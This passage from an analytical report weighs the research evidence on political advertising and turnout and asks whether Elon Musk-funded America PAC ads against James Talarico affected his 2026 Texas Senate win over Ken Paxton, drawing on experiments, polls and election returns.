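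Contact does seem able to change votes when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the other side invests heavily in finding the voters who would mind, an exception that could apply to Talarico. In one such test, mail moved the vote by 3.9 points (interval 1.2 to 6.6). Talarico's past votes on transgender athletes were probably unpopular, since 69% of adults in a 2025 Gallup poll cited by PBS said such athletes should play only on teams matching their birth sex. But the campaign in the mail test first surveyed individual voters to find the persuadable ones, and it is unclear whether America PAC did anything similar.

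In Kalla and Broockman's experiments, even face-to-face canvassing did not, on average, change how people voted in a general election. But the two researchers also cite research showing that it can raise turnout, and by more than other kinds of contact. America PAC's door-knocking may therefore have been a better use of its money than its ads.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, looked for the few very effective ads that might be hidden among many weak ones. They tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 survey experiments with a total of 34,000 people. Each week, they randomly assigned participants to watch either campaign ads or a car insurance ad. The campaign ads moved opinions of the targeted candidate by an average of 0.05 on a five-point scale (standard error 0.02) and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points,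 though the effect on voting intentions was not statistically significant.

The effects varied little from ad to ad. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and ads from outside groups worked about as well as ads from candidates. Partisans and independents also responded similarly. America PAC's basketball video is therefore unlikely to have an effect many times larger than the average.

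Newer research hasn't changed these conclusions much. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 elections, found that content creators shifted political attitudes slightly more than a month of watching CNN had shifted those of Fox News viewers in 2020. Its review of other research suggests that online political ads have weaker effects than either the creators or CNN. Television ads may be somewhat more effective than online ads. The same review cites an estimate that seeing 21 more Democratic than Republican ads raised the Democratic vote share by 0.3 points, mostly by changing who turned out. America PAC's streaming ads may have worked more like television ads than like social media posts, because viewers often can't skip them.

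### Tests of anti-transgender ads

The "they/them" ad of 2024 is the main reason to think America PAC's ads might have beaten these averages. It attacked Kamala Harris over taxpayer-funded transition care for prisoners and said she was "for they/them" while Trump was for "you". Future Forward, the main super PAC supporting Harris, found that one version shifted the race 2.7 points against her among people who watched it, according to a New York Times report cited by The Independent. The Times gave no further details.

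Future Forward had no obvious reason to exaggerate the strength of an attack on the candidate it supported. But without the sample size or margin of error, there is no way to tell how easily chance could have produced the result. It is also unclear whether 2.7 points is the change in Harris's share of the vote or in the gap between the candidates, which changes about twice as much in a two-way race.

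Ground Media (2024), a communications firm that works with the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD, reached a different conclusion about a Trump ad on the same subject. On October 19, 2024, it ran a randomized test on 1,981 adults, including 1,354 likely voters. The ad had no statistically significant effect on support for Trump or on whether people said they would vote. But it made viewers less accepting of transgender people, lowering support for their access to health care by 3.7 points and comfort with having a transgender friend or relative by 3.1.

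These two tests don't necessarily conflict. If Ground Media split its likely voters into equal halves and simply compared them, the margin of error on vote choice would have been about five points, so the test could easily have missed a real shift of 2.7 points. Adjusting for party would make the test more precise, but the firm published neither its estimate for vote choice nor its margin of error. It announced that the ad "fails to achieve its political goals", but a non-significant result can't show that. Good Authority's *The GOP spent millions on anti-trans ads* (2024), a sceptical review by political scientists, relies on this test for its experimental evidence, so it isn't independent confirmation.

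Republicans used anti-transgender attacks heavily in the 2025 elections for governor in Virginia and New Jersey, and lost both. In a memo quoted afterward in NOTUS's *Republicans’ Anti-Transgender Attacks Didn’t Work This Election*, the Democratic firm Global Strategy Group estimated that such ads cut Democratic support by three to four points if the candidate doesn't respond, and that candidates who responded directly won those points back. NOTUS doesn't describe how the firm measured these effects.

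The memo may help explain why Talarico said publicly that he opposed surgery for minors and, in some circumstances, transgender athletes in girls' sports. Adrienne Kimmell, a messaging strategist familiar with the firm's research, told NOTUS that a response must reach the same people as the attack. She also said that both winners in 2025 were mothers with backgrounds in law enforcement or similar work, and that nobody had yet been able to test their approach with a male candidate.

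The American Principles Project, a conservative group that ran such ads, polled 1,500 voters after the 2024 election. It reported that hearing about Harris's position on transition treatment for minors made 52% of voters more likely to choose Trump. But people who already support a candidate often say that any criticism of the opponent makes them more likely to vote for their candidate. Unlike an experiment, the poll had no comparison group to show how people would have voted otherwise.

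A survey by the Democratic firm Blueprint has a similar weakness. HuffPost's *Democrats Debate Impact Of Donald Trump's Anti-Transgender Attacks On Presidential Race* reports that a statement about Harris focusing on "cultural issues like transgender issues" instead of the middle class ranked third of 25 reasons for choosing Trump, and first among swing voters who chose him. This suggests that voters remembered the message, but the statement combined transgender issues with neglect of the middle class, and voters may have responded mainly to the second part.

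America PAC's stated aim was turnout, the effect for which there is the least evidence. A political scientist told The Texas Tribune in *How “wildly successful” anti-trans ads fired up Texas voters for Republicans* (2024) that such messages were "an effective tool for turnout". Andrew Flores of American University said more cautiously in the PBS article that they could mobilize people on the margins. Ground Media asked people only whether they intended to vote. Testing whether the ads get Republicans to the polls would require withholding them from a random group and checking the voting records, as Acronym did with its own ads.

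### Why a survey is not a feed

Future Forward's 2.7 points would be a very large effect if it carried over to an election, but effects measured in surveys are usually smaller in real elections. Campaigns routinely use such tests to choose between ads. Hewitt et al. (2024) describe a collection of these tests from Swayable, whose platform Ground Media used. The collection covers candidates in every toss-up Senate race of 2020 and 2022.

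One difference is attention, since people in a survey have agreed to watch and usually do. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* reports that 91% to 96% of viewers in those experiments remembered seeing a campaign ad. In Acronym's campaign, only 53% of videos played for at least two seconds with half or more of the video visible on the screen. Someone who scrolls past a 15-second video after two seconds may never learn that it is about Talarico.

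The timing of the questions also matters. A survey usually asks for opinions a minute or two after the ad, while a voter may see the ad weeks before voting. Kalla and Broockman's review includes a test of television ads in a race for governor of Texas. The effect was 5.4 points when researchers measured it immediately and about zero when they measured it later.

Participants may also guess what the researchers are looking for and answer accordingly. They usually see an ad from only one side, whereas Texans were seeing ads from both campaigns.

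Survey results can also be too low, because a survey normally shows an ad once, while a real campaign can show it dozens of times. A Democratic pollster compared some small field tests to studying the effects of a single potato chip. Aggarwal and colleagues designed their study partly to answer that criticism, and still found only small changes after showing each person hundreds of ads.

### An illustration for Texas

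The calculation below applies the 2020 turnout result to Texas. It illustrates what different assumptions imply and is not an estimate of what America PAC achieved.

Acronym spent $4.46 for each person reached, but Facebook could find only 60% of the people on Acronym's list, so the cost per person on the list was about $2.68. That is the right cost to use with the 0.4-point rise in turnout, which is an average over everyone on the list, including those who never saw an ad. Some of America PAC's $9.4 million went to printing, but if all of it had gone to digital ads to get Paxton's likely supporters to vote, it would have covered a list of about 3.5 million Texans at $2.68 each.

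Raising turnout by 0.4 percentage points among 3.5 million people would add 14,000 voters. They wouldn't all vote for Paxton, because a campaign has to guess which candidate people support. If 80% voted for Paxton and 20% for Talarico, Paxton would gain a net 8,400 votes, at about $1,120 each. The table keeps the budget and the 80–20 split fixed and varies the other assumptions.

| Texans targeted | Rise in turnout | Extra voters | Net votes for Paxton | Cost per net vote |
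|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 0.1 points | 3,500 | 2,100 | $4,480 |
| 3.5 million | 0.4 points | 14,000 | 8,400 | $1,120 |
| 3.5 million | 0.8 points | 28,000 | 16,800 | $560 |
| 1 million | 0.4 points | 4,000 | 2,400 | $3,920 |
| 1 million | 0.8 points | 8,000 | 4,800 | $1,960 |

The 0.8-point rows use roughly the top of the confidence interval for Biden leaners in 2020. The bottom is about zero, which would mean the ads had no effect. The rows for 1 million people may be more realistic if America PAC concentrated on Republicans who often skip midterms. Each person would have seen more ads for the same money, which might have raised the effect, but probably not in proportion.

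The guess about how the extra voters would split between the candidates matters as much as the turnout effect. If 95% of the 14,000 extra voters in the second row chose Paxton, he would gain 12,600 net votes at about $750 each. If they split 65–35 in his favor, which is closer to the lukewarm supporters in Acronym's test, he would gain 4,200 net votes at about $2,240 each.

The table also leaves out voters who switch candidates. If 2 million of the Texans targeted were going to vote anyway, Kalla and Broockman's average effect of 0.13 points would move 2,600 of them from Talarico to Paxton. That would shift the margin by 5,200 votes, since each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. The confidence interval for the number of switchers runs from a loss of 5,800 for Paxton to a gain of 11,000.

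The Facebook evidence is consistent with a much better return. Allcott and colleagues could rule out only gains above 8.7 extra voters per $1,000, or about 82,000 for $9.4 million. But that figure is the top of a range that also includes a large fall in turnout among the party's own supporters. Acronym's test had far more participants and gives a much narrower range for turnout, so it is the better guide to what America PAC could have expected for its money.

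## Polls, returns and post-election accounts: what happened in Texas

Talarico beat Paxton by 12.1 percentage points, or about 1.2 million votes. The final polling average had Talarico ahead by only about three points. Paxton also did worse than every other statewide Republican candidate, even though his race was the most expensive on the ballot.

### What the polls could detect

Talarico held a narrow lead throughout the campaign. *James Talarico leads Ken Paxton in early Texas Senate returns* (Birenbaum and Guo, 2026) noted that he had been ahead in the polling average for months. He therefore stayed ahead through both America PAC's September videos and Texas PAC's far larger spending later that month. On the eve of the election, eight of 14 forecasters called the race a toss-up, and the other six favoured Talarico.

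A steady lead is weak evidence about whether the ads worked, because polls are too imprecise to detect a small effect. *Texas General Election 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,625 likely voters from September 28 to October 5, as Texas PAC's burst was ending. Its margin of error was three points on any one percentage, which implies about six points on a candidate's lead and more than eight on the change in the lead between two such polls. If America PAC's ads had gained Paxton 8,400 net votes, as in one row of the illustration based on Acronym's experiment, his deficit would have shrunk by less than a tenth of a point.

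Averaging many polls reduces random error but not the errors they share. The Texas average was wrong by about nine points, possibly because pollsters expected too many conservatives to vote. In the early October survey, 48% of likely voters called themselves conservative and 44% approved of Trump. In the exit poll that CNN published, the figures were 38% and 40%. The two polls offered different choices on ideology, which may explain part of the gap in the share of conservatives. But if fewer Republicans voted than pollsters expected, that is some evidence that a campaign meant to turn them out did not work well.

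### The result

In the full count, Talarico received 5,447,080 votes (55.1%) and Paxton received 4,250,704 (43.0%). About 9.9 million people voted, a record for a Texas midterm and 18% more than in 2018 and 22% more than in 2022. They made up 51% of registered voters.

Paxton received about 28,000 fewer votes than when he won re-election as attorney general in 2022, while the Democratic vote rose by nearly two million.

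Democrats won every statewide office on the ballot. The other races are a useful comparison for the Senate race because the same people voted in them on the same day, and their Republican candidates had much less money behind them.

| Office | Republican | Votes | Lost by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate | Ken Paxton | 4.25 million | 12.1 points |
| Governor | Greg Abbott | 4.53 million | 7.1 points |
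| Attorney general | Mayes Middleton | 4.50 million | 6.4 points |
| Lieutenant governor | Dan Patrick | 4.49 million | 6.1 points |
| Comptroller | Don Huffines | 4.51 million | 5.1 points |
| Agriculture commissioner | Nate Sheets | 4.54 million | 4.7 points |

The other five Republicans lost by about six points on average, so roughly half of Paxton's deficit was common to his party and the other half was specific to the Senate race. That half includes the effects of Paxton's scandals, Talarico's appeal and fundraising, and the net effect of all the advertising. If the attacks on Talarico helped Paxton, other factors outweighed that help.

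Before the vote, *Paxton vs. Talarico* (Birenbaum, 2026) listed Republicans skipping the Senate race as something to watch for. That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. Abbott received 275,000 more votes than Paxton, but only about 17,000 fewer people voted for senator than for governor, so most of the Abbott voters who rejected Paxton must have chosen someone else, usually Talarico. He also carried 11 congressional districts that elected Republicans to the House.

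### Who stayed home and who switched

America PAC wanted to reach conservatives who vote in presidential elections but often skip midterms. The exit poll doesn't identify these voters, but it does record how respondents voted in 2024. The last column of the table below is each group's size multiplied by Talarico's lead within it.

| Vote in 2024 | Share of 2026 voters | For Talarico | For Paxton | Effect on Talarico's lead |
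|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 47% | 11% | 86% | −35.3 points |
| Harris | 42% | 98% | 1% | +40.7 points |
| Did not vote | 8% | 81% | 16% | +5.2 points |
| Another candidate | 2% | 74% | 16% | +1.2 points |

Trump won Texas by nearly 14 points in 2024, but among people who voted in 2026, his supporters outnumbered Harris's by only five points. This suggests that Trump's voters were less likely than hers to turn out in 2026. People who voted in 2026 but not in 2024 favoured Talarico by about five to one.

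Vote switching mattered at least as much. If Trump's 2024 voters had backed Paxton as solidly as Harris's voters backed Talarico, Talarico would have led by less than two points. An electorate with more Trump voters could then have elected Paxton.

These figures depend on people's memories. Some who regretted voting for Trump may also have told pollsters they hadn't voted for him, which would make the turnout gap look bigger than it was and the switching look smaller. Texas's voting records would be a better source on turnout, because they show who voted in each election. A researcher could check how many likely Republicans who skipped 2022 but voted in 2024 voted again in 2026. Talarico flipped 19 counties, including Tarrant, which he won by 19 points, but county returns don't show whether a county flipped because people changed sides or because they stayed home.

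Young men swung towards the Democrats more than almost any other group. The Gilmer Mirror's *The GOP attacked his masculinity. James Talarico won over young Texas men* (2026), a reprinted Texas Tribune article, cites a New York Times analysis in which the swing among men under 30 was nearly 67 points. These men were only about 6% of voters, so the exact figure is uncertain. But voters under 30 as a whole favoured the Democratic Senate candidate by eight points in 2024 and Talarico by 60, a change too large to be sampling error.

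America PAC aimed ads at young men in 2024. If its basketball video in Texas was also aimed at them, it was targeting a group that was moving quickly away from Republicans. Talarico was also reaching young men through podcasts, including a nearly three-hour interview with Joe Rogan in July 2025. Dacoda Burkholder, a 25-year-old who had voted for Trump twice, told the Tribune that he liked Talarico as a person and found him less "abrasive" than Trump or Paxton.

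### Did the transgender attacks matter to voters?

Lacy and Washington (2026), in *Anti-Trans Panic Couldn't Save Republicans in Deep-Red Texas*, put Republican spending on anti-trans ads in the state at $78 million, more than twice what Legum had counted by October 1. They cite an analysis by the news outlet Puck that found the ads made up almost half of all ad spending in support of Paxton.

The best-known ad came from Texas PAC, which spent $29 million promoting its claim that Talarico would jail parents. Puck counted 1.9 billion views of that attack by October, or about 100 for every registered voter in Texas. The ad ran only briefly on Meta's platforms, so Texas PAC presumably spent most of the money elsewhere.

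Some voters believed the claim. Rachel Fuller, a Paxton voter in Dallas, told Lacy and Washington she was alarmed that Talarico would call parents abusive for refusing "transgender changes". Julius Ishola, who canvassed Black voters for the Texas Organizing Project, said he often heard people worry that Talarico planned to jail parents. In the exit poll, 90% of Black voters still chose Talarico. The poll covered only people who voted, so it can't show whether the claim kept some Black Texans at home.

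Both accounts concern Texas PAC's accusation, which America PAC is not known to have made. They show that a false claim can spread when a group spends tens of millions of dollars on it, but America PAC's ads had a much smaller budget. It is also hard to tell whether Fuller would have voted for Talarico if she had never seen the ad.

*Why Texans voted in the 2026 midterm election* (Nogueras Ramos, Lozano Carver and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with other voters, whose reasons included faith, the economy and immigration. A handful of interviews can't represent nearly 10 million voters, but these answers fit the national surveys from September, in which few people named transgender issues as a main concern.

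### The field campaign

America PAC's canvassing in Texas may have mattered more than its ads. The group hired canvassers in September, and Mesa said the party depended on the canvassing, but little else is known, including how many people the group hired, how many doors they knocked on or which parts of the state they covered. A door count from the group itself would need checking, given the reports of faked visits in 2024.

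Birenbaum (2026), in *Elon Musk Is Bankrolling Massive Push for Ken Paxton in Texas*, reported that America PAC was also supporting Republicans in the state's five most competitive US House races, so its canvassing served more than one candidate. A canvasser could persuade a reluctant Republican to vote, and that person could then choose the Republican for the House and Talarico for the Senate, which would help America PAC in the first race but hurt it in the second.

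All this makes the effect of the ads very hard to isolate. A turnout campaign normally sends its ads, mailers, text messages and canvassers to the same people. If those people then vote at a higher rate, any of the four could be responsible, or none. To separate the effect of the ads from that of the visits, America PAC would have had to choose at random which households got the ads, a visit, both or neither.

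### Verdicts on Musk's money

Most early verdicts were harsh. Mesa's headline said Musk had "wasted" nearly half a billion dollars. PBS News' *Elon Musk gambled $445 million to boost Republicans in the midterms* (2026), an Associated Press report, called his spending the "worst return on investment" of the midterms. *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026) counted it among the year's most conspicuous and expensive losses.

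All three judged Musk's donations as a whole. The $9.4 million that America PAC had reported spending against Talarico by October is about 2% of the $445 million, so these verdicts could be right about Musk and still provide very little evidence about the ads.

They also rely on hindsight. In September the polls showed a close race for a seat that could decide control of the Senate, so a donor who wanted a Republican majority had good reason to spend there. Nobody could have known then that the polls were understating Talarico's lead by nine points.

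*Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas* (Barrett, 2026) uses a stronger word in its headline, "backfires", which literally means that the spending hurt Paxton. Ciara Torres-Spelliscy, a law professor at Stetson University, told Cameron that spending can hurt a candidate in this way because a billionaire who seems to be trying to buy an election repels some voters.

Talarico tried to use Musk against Paxton, including in an ad about the risk of Musk buying the state. In his victory speech he said that voters had sent a message to "every trillionaire mega donor". But Mesa reported that the campaign had not originally planned to run against Musk and that many voters still admired him as an entrepreneur. Musk's spending may have caused a backlash, but Paxton's 12-point defeat isn't evidence of one, because Republicans who were not the main focus of that spending also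 lost.

Lacy and Washington blamed the message, arguing that a campaign built on fear of transgender people had fallen short, although they thought some of the ads were working. Their criticism is more persuasive as a point about the campaign's priorities. The exit poll found that 59% of Texas voters disapproved of Trump, and 89% of those who disapproved voted for Talarico. An ad about college basketball gave those voters no reason to feel better about the president, though another message from the party in power might not have either.

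The other common explanation for the loss is Paxton himself. Cobler wrote that years of legal and ethical controversies had shadowed his campaign, and the returns partly support this. In 2022 Paxton's winning margin was about one point smaller than Abbott's, but in 2026 he lost by five points more than Abbott did. His impeachment came between those two elections. Still, a Republican who did as well as the rest of the ticket would have lost by about six points, so replacing Paxton might not have kept the seat Republican.

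The day after the election, Musk joked on X, "Guess my election-interfering space lasers didn't work this time." Mesa quotes no Republican defending the programme. The closest anyone came was in October, when America PAC's spokesman said that Musk's money gave the party a fighting chance in a difficult year. A defender could still argue that the money kept a weak candidate from losing by more, which is hard to rule out, but that would be a poor return for a donor who wanted to win the seat.

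### The missing comparison

The election result doesn't show whether America PAC's ads helped Paxton, because nobody observed the same election without them. If the ads gained him 8,400 net votes, he would have lost by 12.2 points without them instead of 12.1, and the headlines about wasted money would have been the same. The result is just as compatible with ads that had no effect or that lost him a few thousand votes.

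The ads were not effective enough to win the race. Closing a gap of 1.2 million votes with $9.4 million would have meant gaining net votes at about $8 each, far below any realistic price.

Comparing races by how much Musk spent on them would also be misleading, because political money tends to go where a party is in trouble. Musk made his two large gifts to the Senate Leadership Fund, for instance, after Republicans had become alarmed about the Texas seat. Across many races, this pattern can make spending appear to cause defeats even if it helps a little.

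The same problem applies to Musk's victories. Trump might well have won in 2024 without the more than $291 million Musk spent on him and other Republicans, although Cameron recalls that people afterwards considered Musk's influence "beyond doubt". The 2024 and 2026 results are both weak evidence about whether Musk's methods work.

Pro-Talarico ads also make it harder to measure the effect of the attacks on him. Political Wire's *Pro-Talarico PAC Pulls Back Curtain On Key Ad* (2026) relays a Politico report that the main super PAC supporting Talarico ran one immigration ad for 244 days in a row. The ad used a speech he gave at a rally against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. If that ad and the attacks both moved votes, their effects would have partly cancelled out, and neither would be visible in the returns.

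America PAC is best placed to measure the effect of its ads if it randomly chose some Texas voters not to receive them, a method Acronym used in 2020.
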